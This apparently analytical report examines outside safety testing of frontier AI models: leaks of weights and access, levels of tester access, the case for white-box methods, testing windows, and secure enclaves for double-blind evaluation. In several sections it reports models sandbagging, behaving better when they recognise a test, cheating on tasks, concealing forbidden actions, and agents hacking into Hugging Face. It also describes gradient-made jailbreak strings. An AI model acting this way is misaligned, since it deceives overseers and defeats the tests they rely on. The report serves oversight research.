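Once weights have leaked, the developer cannot revoke access or add a filter. BitTorrent makes removal even harder because people who download a file also upload pieces of it to others. If a website obeys a takedown request, people can still copy the file from other sources. Users can also turn a copy into new models. After the Mistral leak, somebody quickly produced an unquantised version that others could train further.

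A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off access by cancelling the credential that users send with each request. Meta could not have done anything similar with LLaMA. OpenAI ended the public use of Sora in about three hours. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the order at 5.21 pm and announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all its customers.

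Closing an account does not recover answers that users have already saved, and the developer can do it only after learning that something is wrong. The artists announced what they had done, but the Mythos group reportedly continued for two weeks. Suspension can also affect testers who did nothing wrong. OpenAI shut out artists who had taken no part in the protest, and Anthropic reportedly interrupted the work of honest red-teamers. A developer that gives each tester a separate account, and can tell which one is leaking, can close only that account.

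Leaked weights lose value with time. LLaMA was soon out of date, and Mistral's model was already old when it leaked. Age reduces the risk from competitors, but it helps less when a model can be used to attack computer networks, because an old model may still be capable enough for criminals to use.

The cases compare as follows. The Mythos row follows press reports, and the Oceanus rows rest on claims that Anthropic has not confirmed.

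| Case | What got out | Who passed it on | Motive | Term that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Unknown | Unknown | Approval of researchers; research-only licence |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights | A customer's employee | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Confidentiality of the customer's copy |
| Sora, 2024 | Live access | Artists in the test programme | Protest | Limits on sharing access |
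| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Live access | A contractor's worker | Curiosity | Limits on who could use the vendor's access, and for which models |
| Oceanus resale, 2026 | Live access | Unknown | Money | Limits on sharing access |
| Oceanus outputs, 2026 | Information | Unknown | Unknown | Confidentiality of outputs |

In both cases involving weights, the developer was relying on a promise, because it had no technical control over a copy on someone else's machine. Where only live access leaked, the developer could still cut it off. These cases are a strong argument for hosting a model, but a weak one for refusing outsiders other kinds of deeper access, since none of the leaks came from a tester who was fine-tuning a hosted model or reading its internals on the developer's servers.

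### Has a professional safety evaluator leaked a model on purpose?

None of these is a confirmed leak by an outside evaluator. The Mistral leaker worked for a customer. The LLaMA leaker may have been any kind of researcher, or someone who got hold of an approved researcher's copy. The Sora protesters come closer, since they deliberately opened the model and described red-teaming as part of what OpenAI had invited them to do, but they were artists. The Mythos contractor may have evaluated models in some sense. If the story that a red-teamer sold access to Oceanus is true, that case would qualify or come close.

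The known failures by evaluation firms involved misconfigured tests rather than leaked models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real computer systems from hacking tests, and a single outside partner was responsible for all of those tests. The incidents damaged confidence in outside testing environments. Developers also leak their own secrets. Fortune, which published Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, had been the first to report that Mythos existed, after a security lapse exposed details of the model in a publicly accessible database.

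We can't estimate from a handful of cases how often outside access leads to a leak, because nobody publishes a count of the engagements that went well. The British and American government institutes have reported about 70 assessments between them, which is too few to settle the question. Suppose all 70 involved unreleased models (not all did) and none led to a leak. If 4 per cent of such engagements led to leaks, 70 in a row without one would still happen about one time in twenty. So the record is consistent with a leak rate close to zero, but also with one that most developers would find alarming.

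The cases that become public are probably also unrepresentative of leaks as a whole. Protesters want attention and enthusiasts like to show off their finds, but a spy who copied a tester's files or a rival who bought a tester's login would have good reason to keep quiet. The public learned about the Mythos group because one person decided to talk to Bloomberg.

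## How deep the access goes: queries, fine-tuning and weights

Charnock and colleagues think that outside testers often get too little access. In January 2026 they proposed three levels of access, partly so that developers and testers could describe more clearly what testers were getting.

### Three levels

"Access" covers what a tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester about it, and how much time the tester has.

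Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. A black-box tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Charnock and colleagues still call access black-box when the tester can also use early checkpoints or a version without safeguards, read the model's raw reasoning, or switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data and a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. A white-box tester can see and change all the activations, and also gets the gradients, which show how a small change to the model or its input would affect the result.

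| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with a safeguards-off version and raw reasoning | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, direct tests of the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, the developer's standing instructions to the model, assertions about internal tests | Internal test methods, deployment settings | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data |
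| Time | At least 20 working days | Nothing | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues describe testers at Level 1, the lowest level, as having minimal time, but they set the minimum at 20 working days, the period given as appropriate for most evaluations in the European Union's code of practice. Many real tests last a week or two, so they don't meet even this level.

Authors define terms such as "grey-box" differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) excludes fine-tuning from grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's internals. A developer that announces "grey-box access" therefore tells readers little unless it also lists the permissions.

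Without information about a model, testers can easily misread their results. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who tried to explain a model's odd behaviour by its training on human ratings, then learned after publication that the model had never had that training. A brief note from the developer would have prevented the mistake, while deeper access to the model wouldn't necessarily have done so.

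Time limits what testers can do with their access. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. But during a long testing period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one the testers saw.

### Reading the weights without holding a copy

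A tester can work with a model's weights without possessing them. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The tester can run any process on the model except copying the weights, which stay on the developer's servers. They compared the techniques available at each level of access, from simple question sets to studies of the model's inner mechanisms, and a tester with de facto access could use all the white-box techniques.

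A copy of the weights gives a tester more independence. The tester can keep its questions secret from the developer and repeat the test years later, after the developer has withdrawn the model. But weights given to outsiders can leak, as LLaMA's did, and a developer can offer some of the same benefits by keeping old models available and limiting what it logs.

A ban on downloading weights is not enough by itself. The developer also has to check what its servers return, because those values can reveal information about the model. Inside a model, each connection multiplies a number by a weight. If a tester sees that 0.5 went in and 0.15 came out, the weight must be 0.3. Casper and colleagues warn that a tester who collected enough of these products might reconstruct the model, though they say seeing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. Charnock and colleagues cite research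 that used only output probabilities to work out the size of a model's internal layers.

### One question at three depths

Suppose Calder, the invented developer from earlier sections, has a model that refuses dangerous biology questions, and a tester wants to know whether the model could answer them. The tester has 200 questions about problems that arise in laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and human experts get 60 per cent of them right. These figures are invented.

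With black-box access to the public version, the tester gets refusals on 190 of the 200 questions. After a week of trying to get round them, the tester has 40 answers, of which 22 are right. The model clearly has some ability, but the tester can't tell how it would do on the other 160 questions. Calder then supplies the version without safeguards, which answers all 200 and gets 90 right, or 45 per cent. This shows the tester, without any view of the model's internals, that the refusals were hiding a substantial ability. For measuring that ability, access to the version without safeguards matters more than deeper access to the public version.

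The model's raw reasoning helps explain the 110 wrong answers because it can show whether the model tried and made a mistake or wrote that it ought to hold back. Information from Calder also helps, since the model is more likely not to have known the answers if Calder removed virology papers from the training data.

The tester still doesn't know whether 45 per cent is the most the model can do. With grey-box access, the tester can fine-tune the model on 1,000 solved problems from harmless laboratory work, and the score rises to 58 per cent. None of those problems contained the test answers, so the model probably had most of this ability already and needed practice using it. If the tester had trained it on papers about dangerous viruses instead, a rise would have shown what an attacker could teach the model. This matters if Calder plans to let customers fine-tune the model or if the weights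 might leak.

Output probabilities would also make the measurement more precise. If the model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time, an estimate from ten attempts will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. The probabilities show the 30 per cent directly. This advantage shrinks when a model reasons at length before it answers, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it wrote on that attempt.

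That leaves the possibility that the model is deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call sandbagging. A white-box tester can train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in the activations, to detect when the model has the right answer internally but writes a wrong one. The tester can also find the activations associated with recognising a test, suppress them, and rerun the questions. If the score rises from 58 to 70 per cent, the model was probably holding back. If it stays at 58, the tester has better evidence that this is near the model's limit, though a poor probe or a clumsy intervention could produce the same result.

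Even with the deepest access to the model, testers would need a trial with people to find out whether a novice could do the work in a real laboratory with the model's help.

### The argument for deep access

The modern form of the argument for deeper access comes from Casper and colleagues. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) extends it to models that can detect when they are being tested. The argument depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

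It starts from the premise that a safety test is meant to find the worst a model might do, which is hard to dispute for a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model's average behaviour is little guide to that worst case.

The next premise is that queries alone can't rule out the worst case. Testers can prove that a model is able to give a harmful answer by finding one, but they can't prove that it never will, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If 1,000 varied prompts produce no harmful answers, the tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3 per cent. But the model could still have a backdoor triggered only by a phrase the tester never typed. This premise is also sound, but it doesn't show whether white-box methods do any better.

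Casper and colleagues argue that they do, and their evidence is strongest for attacks. An attacker with gradients can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. This works very well on image classifiers. It is harder on language models because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers have still used gradients to produce strings of apparent gibberish that break a model's safety training. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way on a freely available model. A black-box tester can therefore get some of the benefit of gradients by using an open model.

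There is strong evidence that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove a model's safety training. A tester who can't fine-tune may therefore mistake a suppressed ability for a missing one.

Attacks on a model's internal activations are more debatable. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find this way than through inputs, and that a model which withstands such attacks deserves more trust. But a tester who pushes the activations into an unusual state may cause a failure that no real prompt could, so a successful attack is weaker evidence of danger than a failed one is of safety.

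#### When the model knows it is in a test

Apollo Research adds that current models often recognise tests and sometimes behave better in them. Its best evidence is an experiment that tested whether OpenAI's o3 model would take covert actions. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in an evaluation, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. Both changes went in the expected direction, though the starting rates differ, presumably because the two comparisons used different sets of runs.

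This is good evidence that a model's belief about being tested can change its behaviour. It is weaker evidence for white-box access, because the researchers edited the model's written reasoning, and a developer could let testers do that without showing them any activations.

The case for giving testers access to activations also depends on models sometimes recognising a test without writing so. For this, Apollo Research relies on Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found written signs of such awareness in 0.8 per cent of cases and unwritten signs, detected in the activations, in 6.5 per cent. A tester who read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic also reported that Mythos privately considered whether it was in a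 test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. That awareness rose sharply in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those about shutting it down.

These percentages come from tools that can give wrong results, and they vary widely with the method and the tests, as the gap between 6.5 and 29 shows. An experiment Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 is more convincing. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to suspecting a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An outside tester who could only ask the models questions and read their answers couldn't have run that experiment.

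Activations can also clarify what a model was doing. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes early versions of the model that occasionally took forbidden actions and appeared to hide them. Their outputs and reasoning left the intention unclear, but Anthropic found activations associated with concealment and strategic manipulation.

Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get access to the model's raw reasoning and intermediate activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. It also recommends that if a developer has a tool that suppresses a model's suspicion that it is being tested, outside evaluators should get an equivalent. More generally, it says they should have the same kinds of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

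Only part of this request is white-box by Charnock and colleagues' definition. They count access to raw reasoning and to versions with safeguards turned off as black-box, and fine-tuning as grey-box. A developer could grant much of the request while refusing the most sensitive part, and the argument does not require handing over a copy of the weights.

The sources for this argument are less independent than they appear. Three of the 2024 paper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, and the paper's first author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the proposal for access levels. Apollo Research evaluates models for developers, so deeper access would help its work. The o3 experiment, which Apollo ran with OpenAI, and Anthropic's findings are stronger evidence than the number of papers making the case.

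The rule that outsiders get the same access as insiders seems the most practical part of the proposal. It keeps the cost down because the developer has already built the tools. Its weakness is that a developer that never examines its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them.

### Reasons to settle for less

Some auditors think black-box testing is good enough. In *Black box auditing is fine*, mathbabe (2024), who does such audits commercially, dismissed the paper by Casper and colleagues as the work of academics writing about something that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that such audits reflect how the system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access.

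These points are persuasive when an auditor wants to know how a system treats ordinary users, for example whether it gives worse advice to women. They are less persuasive when a tester wants to know what a model could do for someone who tampered with it, because the tester then needs to get past the model's normal behaviour.

#### Are white-box methods ready?

A developer could reasonably object that giving testers deeper access means taking a security risk for methods that don't yet work well. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers, interviewed 12 researchers, and found that simple queries were enough for many evaluations of the time. The researchers thought that methods for interpreting a model's internals would be especially valuable once mature, but disagreed about how achievable that was. Casper and colleagues also called these methods imperfect. In January 2026, Charnock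 and colleagues found that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so most of the evidence came from open models.

The objection is weaker than it was in 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a probe that reads the model's activations to detect requests related to hacking. Anthropic evidently trusts the method enough to screen all of Fable 5.1's traffic with it. Spotting a topic is easier than spotting deception, though, so this doesn't show that a probe can catch a model that is deliberately holding back.

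#### Cost and security

Deep access takes up staff time at the developer as well as the tester, because someone has to set up the interface, supervise the work and answer questions. Fine-tuning can be especially slow, because engineers may spend weeks or months finding settings that work. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers share their own code and settings so testers don't have to develop their own. A tester with five days would still have little use for activations, which is a reason to lengthen the testing period before deepening access.

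Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 access is feasible today and unlikely to pose significant security risks, whereas Hurel and colleagues rated write access as the riskiest kind. The two views are easier to reconcile if testers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on the developer's servers, though that copy may still be dangerous and needs protection.

#### Letting the developer do it

A developer can avoid giving deep access by having its own staff run the tests or by answering an evaluator's questions. Casper and colleagues describe a version of the first approach in which testers write their code using mock versions of the model and data, then submit it for the developer to run on the real ones. This lets testers design the experiment without access to the real weights. It works best when they know in advance what to look for, because each surprising result means another round of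 requests.

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mostly on information from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, replies to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran only a few tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects that take several weeks. A few outside tests could hardly have covered as much as the benchmarks did, but METR had to trust that Anthropic had run the benchmarks properly, and its own tests were too few to check most of the scores.

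METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's written argument about the risk that its models would automate AI research. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning and the evidence offered, but it can't reveal an ability that Anthropic's own tests missed. A developer's answers are therefore a good supplement to testing, but not a good replacement for it.

#### Is hidden misbehaviour the main danger yet?

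METR and Apollo Research also differ on how urgent the problem is. Apollo Research says evaluators must assume that models always recognise tests and that this materially affects every black-box result. METR (2026), in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested mainly what the model could do, because it thought limited ability was still the more important protection against a catastrophic loss of control. METR was also somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour, which included cheating and concealment, was fairly open. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this behaviour, the company would probably catch something worse.

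METR expects this reassurance to fade. If a future model seems to misbehave less, it might be better behaved or better at avoiding detection, and METR says evaluators can't tell which from ordinary pre-release testing. It describes deep access to the developer's internal systems as the remedy. Access to activations alone wouldn't be enough, because an evaluator would also need to see how the company monitors its models and what that monitoring has found.

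The GPT-5.6 Sol tests also show that deeper access can't fix every problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. It succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, or more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR already had the model's raw reasoning but lacked a set of tasks that the model couldn't exploit.

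### What developers grant

In early 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. Since then, evaluators have seen more of the models' reasoning and more internal company information. But developers' system cards (the reports they publish with new models) and evaluators' own reports contain few signs of direct access to activations.

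OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the raw reasoning. It also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire and instructions for the software that lets the model act as an agent. This is close to Level 1 for model access. METR's report doesn't mention receiving fine-tuning access or activations.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR API access with visible reasoning. According to the model's system card, outside evaluators may test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic also did a white-box analysis of the model, which the card describes. Under Apollo Research's rule of equal access, outside evaluators looking for deception should therefore have been able to do similar work.

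Google and Meta appear less often in detailed accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. Any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so the report shows what four willing companies allowed, and readers can't tell whether another company dropped out.

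Charnock and colleagues describe Level 2 as the current state of the art, but their evidence is patchy. They cite separate cases in which developers offered fine-tuning, output probabilities or control over how a model selects words, but don't identify an evaluator who received the full set for one unreleased model. Government institutes have had unusually deep access to safeguards, including several versions of the filters and details of their known weaknesses.

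#### From no days to four months

Testing windows vary even more than depth of access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) collects the published figures up to April 2026, with quotations from the developers' system cards and METR's reports. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some entries, so figures taken from it are less certain than those taken directly from Anthropic or METR. The figure for UK AISI and Mythos 5.1 comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

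| Model | Tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | Ticong |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen, from Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues, from Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen, from OpenAI's system card |
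| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen, from OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | METR |

These figures measure slightly different things. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before its release on 7 August, but miclchen quotes METR as saying that the evaluation took three weeks. A tester who gets a model a week before launch may have to report several days before the launch date to influence the release decision.

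Short testing windows have left at least one developer without an outside tester's assessment. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time and decided not to give a formal assessment. Declining was more useful to readers than giving a confident verdict based on hurried work, but Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment.

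A developer can give different testers very different access. Anthropic gave METR ten working days with Mythos 5.1 but, according to Ticong, declined to let UK AISI test it before release. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern within the institute and the British government.

Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given external evaluators more than 20 working days of access. Individual red-teamers sometimes had longer. OpenAI's red-teamers began work on GPT-4o in early March 2024, more than two months before its launch, though nobody has published how long each person had access. OpenAI's embedded assessors have since had up to four months, but their work is broader than testing one release, so the two aren't directly comparable.

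Many published accounts leave out details needed to judge a test. Anthropic named the areas in which outsiders had tested Mythos Preview, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its section on external testing omitted the depth of access and the time allowed. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided, but not for how many days. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the result. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a model passed after testers spent three days questioning the public version or a month fine-tuning a version without safeguards.

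## Giving deep access without handing over the model

Calder, the invented developer from earlier sections, didn't let Fenwick Lab fine-tune its model or see its internal workings. It could have allowed both while keeping the weights on its own servers. Developers can also bring testers into their offices, run tests on hardware that hides data from the machine's owner, or supply mathematical proofs about what a model did. Each arrangement keeps the weights away from the tester, but several let the developer see the tester's questions.

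### Both sides have something to hide

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this conflict the mutual privacy problem. It arises when the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. Fenwick, for example, needs activations that Calder wants to hide. Calder wants to read Fenwick's test code to check that it doesn't copy the weights, but Fenwick wants to hide the code because it reveals how the test works.

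Evaluators hide their questions mainly to keep them out of training data, which is why Fenwick objected to Calder's logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the questions could also train a model to underperform on them, hiding a dangerous ability, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves.

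Plain API access doesn't protect an evaluator's questions, because they reach the developer's servers as readable text. The developer can promise not to record them, but the evaluator can't check, and an engineer could save them by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Much of that leakage probably came from questions already on the public internet, so the finding shows that contamination is common, but not that developers train on what evaluators send them. Some test-makers still guard against that possibility. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from ARC-AGI, a puzzle test for AI models, and not on the fully private set.

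### Selected internals through a research API

A research API accepts more than prompts. For example, Fenwick might send a question and ask for the activations at the model's fortieth layer. Calder's server checks that Fenwick is allowed to have them, runs the model, copies the activations and sends them back. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how UK AISI's open-source library vllm-lens already does the copying, by attaching small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs.

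Calder has to limit what it returns, because enough activations can reveal the model's weights. A limit on the amount of data is hard to combine with full activations, because they are so large. If a model has 80 layers, and each produces 8,000 numbers per token at two bytes a number, one token yields 1.28 megabytes. A million tokens yield 1.28 terabytes, which is more than a trillion weights take up at one byte each. It is safer for Fenwick to send its analysis to Calder to run. Calder could, for example, run Fenwick's deception probe on its own servers and return one score per answer.

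Casper and colleagues propose ways to give auditors deep access while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send its tests there. The developer, Calder, then has to trust the evaluator, Fenwick, only with the scores. But Fenwick has to trust that the scores came from the right model, and it has to show Calder both its questions and the signs of deception it is looking for. Bucknall and colleagues make this objection to these proposals.

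### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

In hosted fine-tuning, Fenwick uploads training examples and chooses settings such as the number of passes through the data. Calder trains a separate copy of the model on its own servers and gives Fenwick a name to use for it in queries. Calder keeps the copy's weights and must guard them until it deletes the copy.

Calder learns a lot about the test from the training examples. Fenwick also depends on Calder to train the copy properly, because a run that stopped early could produce a weak model and a falsely reassuring result. Fenwick could check this by adding examples of a harmless skill that the original model lacks, such as a made-up code, and testing whether the copy has learned it. That would catch a failed run, but not a developer who quietly removed the dangerous examples.

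### Working at the developer's offices

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating an incident in which the company's AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), they reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. On-site work suits this kind of investigation because a visitor who finds something odd can ask for another file, so nobody has to plan each step in advance.

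The developer can supervise visitors closely. Charnock and colleagues list precautions used in other industries, including escorts and special rooms for reading documents. The developer can also give testers access through a machine it controls. Apollo Research suggests this for reading large amounts of raw reasoning from unfinished models, with a limit on how fast data can leave the machine.

The evaluator has to trust the developer to produce complete records and allow useful questions. OpenAI and the three reviewers agreed on a scope that excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. That omission was important because an OpenAI analysis, also described by MINT Research, found rising rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model responsible. The developer also takes a risk, because it can't check what evaluators remember. Charnock and colleagues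 warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass on technical knowledge.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding its data from the machine's operator and proving which code ran. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate authenticating the key. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the operator cannot read the data.

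To prove which code is running, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the hashes to produce an attestation report. The report helps only people who know what the hashes should be, so outsiders need the source code and a build method that always produces an identical program. They can then compute the hashes themselves and compare them with the report. The software inside the processor is closed, so everyone has to trust the chipmaker for that part.

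All this protects one user from a dishonest cloud company. An evaluation has two users who don't fully trust each other, so both have to approve the code before it runs on their secrets. But the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's grading code may themselves contain trade secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, lets each side black out parts of its code. A program checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Fenwick could then approve the other side's code without seeing the hidden parts.

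*Double Blind Evals* sets out the procedure, which would work like this for Calder and Fenwick:

1. One of them rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off and no other privilege.
2. Both check the attestation report.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each supplies a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
4. Calder uploads its weights and code, and Fenwick uploads its questions and code, over encrypted connections.
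5. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on.

### What the pilots tested

OpenMined tried a version of this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of AISI's tests. Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the run and adds that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code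 but not its data.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but it didn't protect anyone's real secrets, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues measured the cost of running a model in an enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs large models. They compressed the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to four bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a GPU without an enclave. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU, since the same number of ordinary processor cores outside an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens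 a second. The paper's summary puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure leaves out the enclave. At the paper's prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens with the enclave and $0.12 with the GPU, the enclave costs about 48 times as much.

Newer enclaves include GPUs and are much faster. In 2026 the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a public Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight GPUs, using a service from Tinfoil, the company that published McCann-Sayles and Verma's account. The enclave slowed the model by 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and by 33.4 per cent when vllm-lens was recording activations. The total slowdown from looking inside a model is larger, because the recording method is slow even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that another model, which they don't name, took 0.445 seconds in normal operation, 1.567 with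 recording, and 2.168 with recording in an enclave. That is a nearly fivefold slowdown overall, though they think better software could avoid some of it.

The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The nonprofit AVERI tested it with unused questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a private reserve kept by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test, then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research. Nobody published a safety score, so the pilot provides evidence only about the testing method.

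| Test | Model | Real secrets on both sides? | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* | GPT-2 | No | Not measured |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, compressed | No | About 11 per cent, on the same number of cores |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | No | 6.7 per cent, or 33.4 per cent while recording activations |
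| *Double Blind Evals* | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size undisclosed | Yes | Not measured |

*Double Blind Evals* reports an overhead of less than 5 per cent, but the figure comes from the chipmaker Nvidia. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so nobody has yet shown the full double-blind procedure on a very large secret model. The biggest models need many machines, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted result from one chip may then not give auditors enough information. Larger clusters also create new ways for information to leak. The 2024 pilot team noted that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a developer had built its model.

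### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. Calder would first publish a commitment, which fixes the weights as a hash does. Fenwick would send a question, and Calder would return the answer with a proof that the committed weights had produced it. Fenwick could check the proof without trusting a cloud company or a chipmaker. But Calder would normally see the question, because it does the computing. Homomorphic encryption addresses this by letting a server compute on encrypted questions without decrypting them.

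These methods are too slow for testing large models. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the answer, proving a one-minute answer would take almost 17 hours. Such a proof also covers only the questions asked, so it can't establish that a model would never help a user build a weapon.

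### Does the trade-off go away?

Google researchers Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the new method can "eliminate this compromise" between exposing the questions and exposing the weights. That is nearly true for a fixed list of questions and a model that fits in the enclave, but deeper tests still require much of that compromise.

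#### Tests that nobody can write in advance

An expert who sees a strange answer wants to change the experiment and try again. In the 2024 pilot, the two sides took about 27 minutes to agree on one simple test. At that rate, agreeing on 40 successive experiments would take 18 hours. They could instead approve a general tool once, such as a chat program or a set of commands for reading activations, and let the tester use it freely. But the broader the tool, the harder it is for the developer to predict what will leave the enclave.

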